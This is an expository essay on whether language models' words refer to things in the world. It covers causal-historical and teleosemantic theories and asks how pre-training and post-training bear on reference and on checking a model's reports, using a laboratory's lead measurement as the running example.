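# Can post-training give a language model's words reference, and does it help anyone check what the model says?

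## Background: reference, the stages of training, and checking a report

Reference is the relation between a word and the thing it is about, such as the relation between "Paris" and the city. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn mostly from text. Philosophers disagree about whether the words these programs produce refer to anything, or only seem to because people read them that way. Some think the answer depends on a model's history, especially the later rounds of training, when developers reward accurate answers. The question matters in practice because people now act on what models report about the world.

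Suppose a laboratory has a model write up its results, and the model writes, "The sample contains 3.2 mg of lead." Someone deciding whether to act on that sentence can ask four questions about it.

1. What is it about?
2. Is it true?
3. Does the model believe it?
4. If it is false, could anyone find out?

The answers can easily differ. Suppose the sample really holds 0.32 mg and the report has the decimal point in the wrong place. The sentence is then false but can still be about lead, so a wrong report doesn't show that the words lack reference. A correct report doesn't show that they have it either, since a program that printed figures at random would sometimes print the correct one.

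Whether the model has beliefs is less clear. It would matter a lot to the laboratory whether the model had somehow registered 0.32 but written 3.2, or had the figure wrong throughout. But we can ask what a model's words are about without first settling whether it has beliefs. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) argue that some models' words refer, without taking a position on whether those models understand language or have any mental properties. In *Six misconceptions about large language models*, the psychologist Lin (2026) would reserve words like "belief" for carefully specified functional roles.

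As for finding out, that can depend on something as dull as whether the laboratory kept any of the sample.

Words in the sentence also get their referents in different ways. "The sample" refers to a particular vial because of the job the model is doing that day, while "lead" meant the metal long before anyone built the model. Most of the philosophical argument is about words like "lead", which include names and words for kinds of stuff.

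### Why reference looked like a problem for machines

In *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad asked readers to imagine learning Chinese from only a Chinese/Chinese dictionary. Each string of characters the learner looks up leads only to more strings of characters. Harnad thought this would be very hard for someone learning Chinese as a second language. Codebreakers do something similar with ancient scripts, but only because they can draw on a first language and a lifetime's experience. He thought it would be impossible for someone learning Chinese as a *first* language, and that a purely symbolic AI system, which manipulates symbols by explicit rules based only on their shapes, is in this position. People can interpret the system's symbols, as they interpret the print in a book, but the meaning then comes from the people.

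He proposed tying the elementary symbols to the senses. "Horse" would name whatever a learned detector picks out when it separates horses from mules and donkeys, and more complicated symbols would be built from such names. He thought it too quick to reply that the symbols just need connecting to the world "in the right way", because working out the right way seemed to him nearly the whole problem of cognition.

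Language models are not symbol-shufflers in Harnad's sense. A model turns each token (a word or a piece of one) into a vector, a long list of numbers, and training adjusts the numbers so that tokens that appear in similar contexts get similar vectors. "Lead" should therefore end up near "cadmium". But this nearness is still a relation between words, which is why Coelho Mollo and Millière think the old problem returns in a new form. They distinguish five meanings of "grounding" and argue that the one at issue is *referential* grounding, the link between a representation and the thing in the world that it represents. On their view, Harnad's remedy falls short because it links one representation to another inside the system without explaining how the sensory one connects to the world. Harnad, however, took the connection from horse to detector to be purely causal and therefore not mysterious.

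Thirty years after the dictionary example, the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller described a case closer to a language model in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020). Two English speakers are stranded on separate islands and talk by telegraph over an undersea cable. A clever octopus, which has never seen either island, taps the cable. It knows no English but is good at spotting statistical patterns, and after listening long enough it can predict how one islander will answer the other. Then it cuts the cable and answers in that islander's place. Small talk goes well. When the other islander invents a coconut catapult and sends instructions for building one, the octopus can congratulate her without being found out, although it has no idea what a coconut is. But when she reports that a bear is attacking her and asks how to make a weapon from some sticks, the octopus has nothing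 useful to send.

Bender and Koller concluded that a system trained only on linguistic form cannot learn meaning, which they defined as the relation between expressions and what speakers intend to communicate with them. In their thought experiment, an octopus that has learned language only by intercepting messages cannot tell someone how to fend off a bear with sticks. Current models readily suggest something sensible, so the example was a poor forecast of what text-trained systems could do. A sceptic can grant this and still ask whether the octopus's word "coconut" ever referred to coconuts.

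Mandelkern and Linzen (2023) point out in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* that Bender and Koller's octopus argument is mainly about whether a system could learn how words relate to meanings. Whether the system's words have referents is a slightly different question, because someone could in principle use a word that refers without having learned much about what it refers to.

### Reference through a chain of use

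People seem to do this all the time. On an older view of names, which lecture notes from the University of Notre Dame call "descriptivist", a speaker associates a name with certain properties, and the name refers to whatever has them. The philosopher Saul Kripke instead explained reference by the name's history. Sider's *Kripke's Theory of Reference* quotes the central passage, in which a baby is born, his parents name him, they talk about him to their friends, and the name spreads "from link to link as if by a chain". Someone at the far end of the chain who has heard of the physicist Richard Feynman can refer to him without remembering who mentioned him or being able to say anything that singles him out.

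On the causal-historical account, an initial dubbing fixes what a name refers to, and later speakers borrow the reference from earlier ones. As the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Historical causal theories* puts it, "borrowers do not have to remember lenders". It is enough that the right historical links exist.

Mandelkern and Linzen give an example of how little a speaker needs to know about someone to refer to them with a borrowed name. Luke, who is taking a logic class, has read only one sentence about the mathematician Peano, and it falsely credits him with Gödel's proof that arithmetic is incomplete. Luke repeats the sentence in a text message. His message is plainly false, and it is about Peano, because the chain through which Luke got the name leads back to Peano. If Luke's word "Peano" referred to whoever fits his beliefs, it would refer to Gödel and the message would be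 true.

Kripke and Hilary Putnam extended the account to words for natural kinds, such as "lead". Putnam imagined a Twin Earth whose rivers contain a liquid that looks and behaves like water but has a different chemical make-up, XYZ. Before anyone on either planet knows chemistry, speakers on both have the same beliefs about what they call "water". Their words still refer to different liquids, H₂O here and XYZ there, because each community's use of the word developed through contact with a different liquid. Putnam's other well-known case is about elms and beeches. Many English speakers can't tell the two trees apart, but one who points at an elm and says "This is a beech" has still said something false. This is partly because of the word's history and partly because ordinary speakers defer to experts, using "beech" for whatever the experts use it for. In the same way, a clerk who can't tell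 lead from tin can pass on a message about lead.

Mandelkern and Linzen acknowledge that the dubbing is an idealization. No one could say when somebody first called lead "lead". The account also leaves open the large question of what it takes to become a link in the chain. Luke belongs to a community of people who talk about Peano, but it is unclear whether a program that has read the same sentence does too.

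### Information plus a history of selection

The causal-historical account starts from words in public use. Teleosemantics, the other relevant family of theories, mostly starts from states inside an organism or machine. It proposes explanations of what gives such a state its *content*, which is what the state represents and therefore what would make it correct or incorrect.

Whatever can represent can also misrepresent, so a theory of representation has to allow for mistakes. The obvious first theory, that a state represents whatever causes it, does not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) illustrates the problem with an example. Cats usually cause Joan's thought that there is a cat, but one day a small fox causes it. We would like to say that she has made a mistake. But if the thought represents whatever causes it, its content is something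 like "a cat or a small fox", and Joan was right. The same reasoning would make every other apparent mistake correct.

Carrying information isn't enough to make something a representation. Smoke carries information about fire because fire causes it, but by that standard every effect carries information about its cause, and nobody wants to call every effect a representation. The philosopher Fred Dretske used a strict notion of indication, on which a state indicates that something is so only if it is so. This rules out mistaken indication by definition.

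Function makes error possible. A damaged pineal gland that can't secrete melatonin still has the function of secreting it, which is why we can call it damaged. Most teleosemanticists explain function through history: an item's function is whatever past items of its type did that explains why selection kept them. Hearts make a thumping noise, but selection kept them because they pump blood, so pumping is their function. On this view, roughly, an internal state represents something when it carries information about that thing, and this is why the system uses the state and why selection kept it. The state misrepresents when it occurs without the thing it has the function of tracking. Cells in the visual cortex have the function of detecting edges, so when an optical illusion activates them with no edge present, they are in error in the same sense that the gland is damaged.

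The selection can happen through learning as well as biological evolution. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists several theorists, including Dretske, who hold that learning can also confer functions, which is why the theory could apply to trained models. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, a 2026 blog post about their paper of the same name, Coelho Mollo and Millière say that reference takes two broad ingredients, a causal-informational link to the world and a suitable history of selection. Their most straightforward argument that language models have such a history appeals to fine-tuning.

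An artefact such as a computer's trackpad also has a function, moving the cursor, but arguably it gets that function from what its designer or user intended. A theory of where content comes from can't rely on functions of that sort without being circular, because intentions already have content.

The standard example is a frog whose visual system produces a signal when something small, dark and moving crosses its view, and whose tongue then darts out. In the past, such things were edible often enough that frogs that did this got fed. Philosophers disagree about what the signal represents. Ruth Millikan focuses on the prey-catching system, which uses the signal. Its function is to get food into the frog, and it does that in the normal way only when the signal corresponds to food, so she concludes that the signal means that frog food is there. Karen Neander focuses instead on the visual system,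 which produces the signal. She argues that this system can't detect nutritional value, and that selection can't have favoured an ability past frogs never had, so the signal means only that something small, dark and moving is there.

If an experimenter flicks a lead pellet past the frog, the frog snaps at it. On Millikan's reading, the frog has misrepresented the pellet as food. On Neander's, it has correctly represented a small, dark, moving thing that happens not to be food. Neander's reading still allows for mistakes, since a frog with damage to its thalamus will snap at an experimenter's hand, which is neither small nor dark. But the two readings disagree about whether the snap at the pellet involves an error, even though the frog, its evolutionary past and its behavior are the same on both. So anyone who wants to say what a state represents has to settle what the selection was *for*,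 as well as know that there was selection.

### The stages of training

For a language model, the relevant history is a series of training stages followed by use. Training adjusts the model's weights, the very large set of numbers that determine how it responds to an input. Developers sometimes interleave or repeat the stages, but the usual order is as follows.

*Pre-training* comes first and uses by far the most text. The model reads a sequence of tokens and assigns a probability to each possible next token. The training procedure compares this with the token that actually came next and adjusts the weights to make that token more probable in that context. The quantity it drives down is the cross-entropy loss,

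$$L = -\sum_t \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{t-1}),$$

where $x_t$ is the token at position $t$. If a lab report in the training text reads "the sample contains 3.2 mg of lead" and the model gave "lead" a probability of 0.25 at that point, the loss there is about 1.39. Had it given 0.5, the loss would be about 0.69. The weights change at every step, and the signal comes entirely from the text: if the report was wrong about the sample, the loss is exactly the same.

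Post-training is all the training that follows pretraining, and it starts with *instruction tuning*. The developer collects instructions paired with good responses and trains the model to produce those responses, so that it answers a request instead of just continuing the text plausibly. This training changes the weights again, but the signal now comes from the example responses, and so from whoever wrote or chose them.

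*Preference tuning* works by comparison. A rater, who may be a person or another model, sees two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one by some standard such as helpfulness, harmlessness or factual accuracy. In the best-known method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the developer uses many such choices to train a second model, the reward model, which predicts how raters would judge a response. The language model then trains against those predictions. In the usual form the aim is to maximize

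$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,r(x,y)\,] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0).$$

Here $r(x,y)$ is the reward model's score for response $y$ to prompt $x$. The second term penalizes drift from the starting model $\pi_0$, and $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and adjusts the language model to make the responses raters preferred more probable and the ones they rejected less probable. Both methods change the weights based on raters' judgements. A rater comparing two write-ups of the lead result may or may not have the instrument reading.

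*Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* replaces the rater with an automatic check. A program runs unit tests on the model's code, a proof checker checks its proof, or a script compares its number with a stored answer. Responses that pass earn a reward, and the weights change to make such responses more likely. The signal comes from whatever the check consults. For the lead report, that could be a figure on file that someone had to measure.

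Instruction tuning and RLHF update the same weights that hold the model's knowledge and skills, so the result is a different model. One of the six misconceptions Lin lists is that post-training only adds a removable layer of manners over the existing model. Products often also have separate filters, which a company can add or remove without retraining the model.

The next stage is *use after release*, when the weights ordinarily stay fixed. If the chemist reads the write-up and types, "No, that should be 0.32," the correction becomes part of the conversation. The model can use it as long as it stays within the context window, the stretch of text the model can take in at one time. The product may also save the correction outside the model, in a user profile or a database, and feed it back into later prompts. The company may also log the exchange and use it in a later round of training, which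 would be the first time the correction changed any weights. Ratings, accepted edits and corrections like this one all count as deployment feedback, whether or not they are ever used in training.

The system around a model can matter a lot even when the model's weights don't change. Lin cites FreshQA, a test of factual questions, on which retrieved documents improved the accuracy of GPT-4, an older model, by 32.6 to 49 per cent. Many current products also let the model run code, search and act on the results. Coelho Mollo and Millière ask whether the model, some component or the whole system has the content in such cases, but they don't answer the question.

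### When a report is checkable

A report is *checkable* when an overseer would have a practical way to find out if it were false. The overseer is the person or organization that has to decide how far to rely on the report. By this definition, true reports can be checkable too.

The most important word in this definition is "practical". If the laboratory kept half the sample and has a working spectrometer, a technician can measure the lead again this afternoon, so the report is checkable. If the first measurement used up the whole sample and nobody saved the instrument's output, the sentence is still true or false and "lead" still refers to lead, but no one will catch an error. Timing also matters, because a second measurement is of little use to the doctor if it arrives after the patient has had the treatment. So does position, because the technician can check a figure that a customer in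 another country can only accept or reject.

People can also check a report without first settling the theory of reference. If a random sentence generator printed "The sample contains 3.2 mg of lead", the technician could take the sentence in its ordinary English sense and test it, even though hardly anyone would say that the generator had referred to the metal. How much it helps an overseer if a model's own words refer is disputed. It depends partly on the report's answerability (whether a mismatch with the facts can affect what happens to the report) and partly on corrective control (whether the deployed system can detect and repair a new error).

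## Whether the words already refer before post-training

By the end of pre-training, a model has processed the words "lead" and "Peano" many times in text by people who were talking about lead and Peano. If that is enough to make the model's own uses of those words refer, post-training can't be the source of their reference.

### Luke and the ants

Mandelkern and Linzen argue that pre-training may be enough for a language model's words to refer. They compare a text message from Luke, "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete", with ant tracks in the sand that happen to form the same sentence. Luke has said something false about Peano, but the ants haven't said anything, even though you can read their tracks as a sentence. Mandelkern and Linzen ask whether a language model that produces the sentence is more like Luke or the ants.

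The case for Luke has roughly these steps.

1. Luke's "Peano" refers to Peano, and the pattern in the sand doesn't.
2. The difference can't lie in what Luke knows or has experienced, because his one substantive belief about Peano is false and fits Gödel instead.
3. The difference is that Luke's word has a history, running through a community of speakers, that leads back to Peano.
4. The strings in a model's training text have histories of the same kind.
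5. A model trained on that text belongs to the speech community, in whatever sense it takes for the history to carry over to the model's output.
6. So the model's "Peano" refers to Peano.

The first three steps are ordinary externalism, the view that what a word refers to depends partly on facts outside the speaker's head. The fourth is hard to deny, since people wrote the text. The argument depends almost entirely on the fifth, which Mandelkern and Linzen don't claim to have proved. Their evidence is that systems such as ChatGPT talk and respond in ways that look like ordinary language use, which makes them more like Luke than the ants.

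This evidence is hard to apply to a model before post-training, because much of ChatGPT's ordinary manner comes from post-training. Steffen Koch, in *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?* (2025), points out that a model without instruction tuning might respond to "What is the capital of France?" with "What is the capital of Germany?" Mandelkern and Linzen mention that the philosopher Patrick Butlin thinks externalism supports reference for chatbots but not for language models as such. If a system joins the speech community by taking part in conversation, then post-training matters because it teaches the model to converse, not because it makes the model accurate. But conversation seems the wrong requirement, because someone who answered every question about France with a question about Germany would still be asking about Germany.

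A member of the community may also need to be able to draw the usual inferences from a word, such as from "This is an elm" to "This is a tree". Mandelkern and Linzen reply that a language model should meet this requirement easily, since it learns connections between words. The difficult requirement is intention.

### What it takes to pass on a name

Kripke's account of how a name spreads requires the person receiving the name to intend to use it with the same reference as the person they got it from. If you hear the name "Napoleon" and decide to give it to your pet aardvark, you don't meet this condition, and your use of the name doesn't refer to the emperor. A model that can't intend anything would seem to fail the condition with every name it picks up.

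Mandelkern and Linzen distinguish a demanding version of the condition from a modest one. The demanding version requires a speaker to intend the name to refer to whoever fits her substantive beliefs, and Luke's case shows that this is wrong. The modest version requires only an implicit intention to follow her community's usage. We credit small children with that intention, though they could not explain what a speech community is. Mandelkern and Linzen leave open whether a model could have it.

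Koch assumes that models have no mental states and argues that the names in their output refer anyway. His argument depends on distinguishing the original dubbing, which fixes a name's reference, from the borrowing that transmits it. A model can't perform a dubbing such as naming a baby, but it doesn't need to when it uses a familiar name, because people have already fixed that name's reference.

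Koch thinks that transmitting a name's reference doesn't require an intention every time the name is used, because people use names more or less automatically. Once a speaker has a name, it is enough that she doesn't form an intention to use it for something else, and a system without intentions can hardly fail that test. Acquiring the name requires more, since making the same noise as other people doesn't put anyone in a chain. Koch thinks something must also ensure continuity between other people's earlier uses and the speaker's later ones. People ensure this by intending to, whereas a language model's design ensures it, because developers build the model to use words as its training text uses them. Koch locates this process in pre-training, so on his account a name has its referent before post-training starts.

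Mitchell Green and Koch agree that a language model's words refer, but they disagree about why. Koch claimed that models use words in "just the same way" as the texts they learn from. In *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning*, Green objected that models build vectors out of word statistics, which is not obviously what people do, and that a text-only model can't look at a beach ball and call it red. Koch replied in *What does it take to establish reference in LLMs?* that he meant the practice of using a name, not the mechanism behind it, and that the causal theory never required speakers to recognize what they name. Green thinks it is enough for reference that the machine produces words in a way that is sensitive to grammar, much as someone who repeats a Swahili sentence without understanding it has still produced a word for dogs. Koch thinks this condition is too weak, because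 a speaker who coughs and happens to make a sound like "go" hasn't used the word.

A weakness in Koch's position is that a design has a purpose only because somebody gave it one, so the account again depends on an intention, in this case the developers'. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?*, a reply to Koch whose subtitle includes "Design Intention and Derivative Reference", denies that a model's uses of names are connected to human chains of communication, but holds that the outputs can still have meaning and be true or false. This disagreement may not matter much to someone who has to act on a model's report.

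### Which words this covers

Mandelkern and Linzen's examples are mostly names and words for natural kinds. Koch extends the argument to what the philosopher Christian Nimtz calls *paradigm terms*, which apply to whatever is of the same kind as certain samples in the actual world. "Water", for example, applies to whatever is the same liquid as the samples. "Gold", "tiger" and "electron" work similarly, and Koch also includes words for social kinds, such as "money" and "point guard".

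In *On the referential capacity of language models*, the linguists Baggio and Murphy accept the argument for what they call an important but narrow class of expressions, but complain that its wording invites people to apply it to words in general. "Here" and "now" need a speaker located in space and time, and it is unclear where a language model is. "Us" and "them" usually depend on whom the speaker has in mind. "Democracy" and "love" have long histories of use, but Baggio and Murphy think those histories lead back to concepts rather than to things in the world.

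Other words have a settled meaning, but what they apply to still depends on context. A five-year-old boy who is 130 cm tall is tall for his age and short for a human being. We can't learn from the history of the word "tall" which comparison applies in a particular sentence.

### Why "water" doesn't mean oxygen

Ostertag (2025), in *Language Models and Externalism*, argues that a word's history doesn't generally ground its reference, even in the favourable cases. He starts from the idea that explanations are contrastive, meaning they tell us why one thing is so *rather than* another. Suppose John has paresis. Only people with untreated syphilis get this disease, and only one in ten of them gets it. If John had untreated syphilis and José and Maryan didn't, that explains why he developed paresis and they didn't, but not why he was among the one in ten. His untreated syphilis is a *difference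 maker*, something present in his case and absent from theirs.

In Putnam's example of two planets, "water" on Earth refers to H₂O rather than XYZ because H₂O is in the history of the word and XYZ isn't. But that history doesn't explain why "water" refers to H₂O rather than oxygen, since every time anyone on Earth was in contact with H₂O, they were also in contact with oxygen.

One repair Ostertag considers is that ordinary speakers defer to chemists, who supposedly use "water" only for pure H₂O. But chemists also ask for glasses of drinking water. Even at work, a chemist preparing a warm bath will accept normal isotopic variation in the water, while one running an isotopically sensitive experiment won't. Ordinary speakers would have to defer to the right uses by the right chemists, and it is hard to see how they could do that without the beliefs and discriminating abilities that the bare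 history was supposed to replace.

One could deny that we have to explain why a word refers to one thing rather than another. Ostertag replies that, even so, "because the word traces back to H₂O" is a poor explanation, since the word also traces back to oxygen. He seems to be right. If a word's "natural history" is only a record of the causes that led to it, it doesn't settle what the word refers to.

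But this problem is about how people *fixed* the reference of "water", and Koch's distinction gives the inheritance argument a good reply. People made "water" refer to H₂O and not to oxygen, however they did it, long before anyone trained a language model. A child who learns the word doesn't have to solve the problem again, and couldn't. Mandelkern and Linzen also describe the training text as having histories "of referential use", which is more than causal contact.

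This reply does not refute Ostertag's other point, that on Kripke's own account intentions connect the speakers in a chain. He accepts that a model's outputs could in principle refer if models can have such intentions, or if reference turns out not to require deferring to other people's usage, but he doubts that either is true.

### The argument from missing intentions

*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (Hattiangadi and Schoubye, 2025) turns this doubt into a general argument. Its premises are that words need certain intentions behind them to have literal meanings, and that language models can't have those intentions.

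For the first premise, Hattiangadi and Schoubye describe a woman called Sita who sees a cricket bat stuck in a window, mistakes it for the animal, and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a cricket bat and naturally takes her to mean one. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge that she did not say something true. What she meant by "bat" seems to have determined what she said, even though nobody present would have interpreted her that way.

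They then argue more generally that any string of marks could belong to infinitely many possible languages, so something about the speaker has to connect the marks to one of them. The speaker must have the necessary attitudes, but these can be implicit, so Sita needn't think about conventions when she speaks.

The second premise rests partly on how models process text. Hattiangadi and Schoubye say that a model encodes "bat" as the same vector whether the text is about mammals or cricket. They also say that if most uses of "Muhammad" in the training text refer to a famous boxer, then on the inheritance view a model that tells some other Muhammad his credit score would be referring to the boxer.

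The part about vectors is wrong as a description of current models. A word may have a single vector where it enters the network, but later layers change the vector according to the surrounding words. Mandelkern and Linzen cite work on BERT, an early language model, in which the vectors for an ambiguous word fell into separate clusters for its different senses. They use the sentence "Kim won't eat the kiwi", where the neighbouring words would help to tell the fruit from the bird. Similarly, the context in "3.2 mg of lead" shows that "lead" means the metal and not a dog's lead. Muhammad's name presumably reaches the model with his account details, and Koch allows that a chatbot can inherit a name's reference from a user's message for the length of a chat.

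Hattiangadi and Schoubye could reply that nothing about either cluster of vectors makes it stand for flying mammals. They imagine a language, English\*, with the same syntax as English but very different meanings. If the statistics of the text were also the same, a model trained on English\* would have the same weights and produce the same strings as one trained on English.

That is true, but an externalist should expect it. The two models could be internally identical while their words referred to different things, because different communities wrote the training text, just as "water" refers to different things on Earth and Twin Earth. The example is a problem only for someone who thinks the weights alone determine reference.

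So the argument depends mainly on its first premise. In *Reference without intentions in large language models* (2025), Pepp thinks we should not look to intentions to decide whether a model's words refer. Hattiangadi and Schoubye count Pepp among those who think a model's output gets its meaning in something like the way a copy does. They agree that a photocopy of Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* is meaningful although the photocopier intends nothing, because Carson supplied the intentions and the machine preserved her text. So something can pass on a meaningful word without an intention of its own, provided that its input is meaningful and the process preserves that meaning.

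It is less obvious whether a language model is such a process, because most of its sentences are new. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, approach this question through simpler programs. Suppose a program picks single words at random from human text and prints them. Each "Shakespeare" it prints is copied from someone's use of the name and refers to the poet. But if it happens to print "Shakespeare was born in 1564", the sentence as a whole means nothing, because only chance put the words together.

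Suppose a program takes a human sentence and replaces the name in it with another name drawn at random. It might print "Plato was born in 1564". This is false, and perhaps nobody has written it before, but it seems to mean something because the program reliably keeps the structure of the original. Lederman and Mahowald think language models preserve a higher-level feature, which they call *intelligibility*. A string is intelligible if someone could understand it by the conventions of the language. Models trained on intelligible text mostly produce intelligible text, but they would produce gibberish if trained on gibberish. Lederman and Mahowald explicitly apply this to models without RLHF.

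A machine can copy words without responding to their intelligibility. A photocopier responds only to patterns of light and dark, and its copies are still copies of words. So a model's output can consist of words even if, as Hattiangadi and Schoubye object, models respond only to statistical stand-ins for intelligibility. Hattiangadi and Schoubye, like Baggio and Murphy, also object that models work with tokens, which aren't words. One tokenizer splits "motionlessness" into "motion" and "lessness", and the second piece has almost no history of use. But words can be built from pieces that aren't words, as when a typesetter sets a book letter by letter.

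For words like "Peano" and "lead", the inheritance argument seems more convincing than the objection from intentions. The objection is much stronger where a word's history leaves more than one possible referent, as with a pronoun that could refer to either of two people. If the context doesn't decide between them, it is hard to see what else could when a model produced the text. Readers will usually choose the sensible interpretation anyway. Hattiangadi and Schoubye use the term *ersatz* meaning for the meaning readers attribute to a text by treating it as if a competent speaker had produced it, and they accept that people can learn things from text that has only ersatz meaning.

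### If words never refer

Baggio and Murphy object more radically that words don't refer to things in the world at all, whoever produces them. On their internalist view, a word is more like an instruction to the mind, and people do the referring. In their example, two men are chasing each other, and we can say that John chased James athletically but not skilfully, and that James chased John unathletically but skilfully. No single event could be both skilful and unskilful, so they conclude that such sentences reflect how people conceive of events more than how the world is.

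Whether or not this is convincing as a theory of language, it doesn't separate models from people. Mandelkern and Linzen asked whether a model's sentence is more like Luke's or more like the pattern in the sand. If Luke's "Peano" doesn't refer either, the model's words lack only what everyone's words lack. Baggio and Murphy also think models lack the mental structures that allow people to refer. But that concerns whether the model itself refers, and the inheritance argument was about whether its words do.

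Baggio and Murphy also want to be able to say that a model's biography of Peano gets things wrong. They suggest that its sentences can be *about* whatever they would be about if a person had produced them, which is nearly as good as reference for someone checking the biography. As it stands, the suggestion is too broad, because the ants' tracks in the sand would also be about Peano if a person had made them. To exclude the ants, Baggio and Murphy would have to explain where the model's sentences came from, and the obvious explanation is that the model learned from people who were writing about Peano.

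They ask, apparently as a challenge, whether a model trained only on accidental ant tracks would be of any philosophical interest, even if it were as fluent as one trained on Wikipedia. An externalist can easily answer that such a model's words wouldn't refer, because nobody had ever used its training text to refer to anything.

### Names that no text contains

Inheritance can't explain how a name refers if the model made it up. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to choose a real historical figure, invent a new name for that person and give some facts. It came up with "Marion Starlight", who was born in the 18th century, wrote a famous pamphlet against the French monarchy, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety, became paranoid and was executed in the Thermidorian Reaction. This sounds like Robespierre, and they think the name plausibly refers to him. But if GPT-4 did the task properly,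 nobody in its training text had ever called him that.

In their second example, a model draws a new picture out of keyboard characters, names its parts and describes the picture using those names. Here the parts themselves didn't exist until the model drew them.

If the model has no intentions, someone else's intentions would have to connect the new name to its referent. Lederman and Mahowald consider four groups of people and find a problem with each.

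- **Raters in preference tuning.** Lederman and Mahowald conjecture that models without this training could do the task well enough for their names to have an equal claim to refer.
- **The model's creators.** A thermometer can show a temperature that nobody has ever thought about, because its maker meant the numbers to stand for temperatures. But suppose one team builds a model to measure the probability of sentences and another builds the same model as a chatbot. It would be odd if the invented name referred in only one of them.
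- **The user.** A program that generates random prompts might hit on the same request by chance, and the model's answer would be no different.
- **The reader.** If it is enough that readers can learn something from a word, then a frog that croaks something like "rain" only on nights before it rains has used an English word.

Most of these replies rely on the intuition that "Marion Starlight" would still refer if the people in question had no relevant intentions. Someone who doesn't share this intuition can say that the name refers when a user asks for it but not when a random program does.

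The name also doesn't clearly refer to Robespierre, because much of the description fits Saint-Just too, who sat on the same committee and was guillotined on the same day. We could ask a human author which of them she had in mind. Kripke allows a speaker to introduce a name by description, and Koch thinks a model could in principle do this too, with users then picking up the name. But if the description fits two people, it doesn't determine which of them the name refers to.

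Lederman and Mahowald favor the view that the model did have someone in mind, in an undemanding sense. According to *interpretationism*, a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if attributing them to it explains its behavior accurately, across many situations, and without too much work. Consciousness isn't required. If this is right and models qualify, a model's new names are no harder to explain than a person's. The second premise of the argument from missing intentions would then fail for every word. Lederman and Mahowald also have some sympathy for the alternative, which is to accept that old words inherit their reference but deny that the new names refer.

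Language models often make up names in ordinary work. A model writing software names files and variables, and one summarizing experiments may label an unnamed compound so that it can mention it again. Someone can usually point to the file or the compound, so a reader can find out what the name is for even if philosophers disagree about whether it refers. Names that developers introduce through fine-tuning raise separate questions.

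### Sorting the terms

The answer can vary between words in the same sentence, as it does for "lead" and "the sample" in the laboratory's report.

| Does the term have an inherited referent? | Example | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Plausibly yes | "lead", "Peano" | People fixed the reference, and the training text carries on their use of the word. |
| No | "the sample", "Marion Starlight" | Nobody in the training text used the expression for this thing, so any referent has to come from somewhere else. |
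| In dispute | "democracy" | Koch's account of social kinds might cover it, while Baggio and Murphy trace it to a concept. |

A model can inherit a word's referent and still handle the word badly. Rhee (2026), in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, accepts that chains of use can connect a model's words to things, but argues that this doesn't explain how a model selects from everything it has absorbed about a name, as it must to tell Paris in France from Paris in Texas. Post-training might well improve that selection without changing what either name refers to.

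Readers who agree with Hattiangadi and Schoubye will want to remove "lead" and "Peano" from the top row. On their view, training the model to be more accurate wouldn't justify putting the words back. They describe fine-tuning as much the same process of predicting tokens, on more specialized data, so it wouldn't give the model the intentions it lacked after pre-training.

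## How post-training could add reference: the argument from selection

The word "Canberra" could refer to the city whenever a model prints it, even if nothing inside the model represents the city. Coelho Mollo and Millière think that some of a model's internal states, the patterns of numbers it computes while processing text, do represent things in the world. The clearest reason to think these states represent anything, in their view, is that developers train models to be accurate. On this argument, if a state that represents Canberra helps cause the model to print "Canberra", then the printed word also refers to Canberra, however readers interpret it.

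### Five kinds of grounding

People use "grounding" for at least five different connections. With the representation of the word "dog" as the example, Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish them like this:

| Kind of grounding | What it connects the representation to |
|---|---|
| Referential | Dogs |
| Sensorimotor | A mental image of a dog, or some other sensory or motor representation |
| Relational | Representations of other words, such as "pet" and "furry" |
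| Communicative | Another speaker's representation, when two people work out that they mean the same thing |
| Epistemic | Stored information about dogs |

Only referential grounding connects the word "dog" to actual dogs. Harnad's remedy, sensorimotor grounding, connects the word only to another representation, such as a mental picture. The picture may look like a dog, but then the resemblance connects it to dogs, not the link between word and picture. Linking words to stored information has the same problem. MYCIN, an early expert system for diagnosing blood infections, compared a patient's symptoms with a store of medical rules, but something still had to make those rules be about infections. Agreement between speakers doesn't solve the problem either, because two speakers can agree on what they mean only if they already mean something. Coelho Mollo and Millière allow a partial exception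 for words like "and" and "or", whose meaning may consist entirely in the inferences they license.

Even critics accept this part of the argument. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’?*, thinks the problem is still unsolved but agrees that referential grounding is the kind that matters. Rhee agrees that links between words aren't enough, but objects to treating them as a side issue. A model trained on text has only those links to learn from. If it represents dogs at all, it does so through relations between words that result from people's dealings with dogs.

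### Information and selection

Coelho Mollo and Millière apply the two teleosemantic conditions, information and a history of selection, to a model's internal states.

The model can get the information indirectly, as most people who talk about enriched uranium do. People who worked with uranium based their writing on what they found, and training made the model's states depend on that writing. Even word order can carry information about the world. For example, "Veni, vidi, vici" lists three events in the order they happened.

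Experiments also provide some evidence that text-trained models pick up the structure of what people write about. Coelho Mollo and Millière cite work in which a simple linear map from an image model's vectors into a language model's input often let the language model caption pictures accurately. They don't think this similarity in structure amounts to reference, because mappings between two sets of things are easy to find, and if any mapping would do, almost everything would represent almost everything else.

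They regard the information condition as easy to meet. It is much harder to show that a model's states have the *function* of carrying information about uranium, because developers trained the model to predict text.

The argument from selection depends on a distinction between proximate and ultimate functions. A language model's proximate function is to predict the next token, and the text alone determines whether it succeeds. An ultimate function is what the model is supposed to achieve *by* predicting tokens, such as describing the world accurately. Similarly, a heart moves blood by contracting. If training kept a state because it helped the model get the facts right, then whether that state succeeds depends on the facts.

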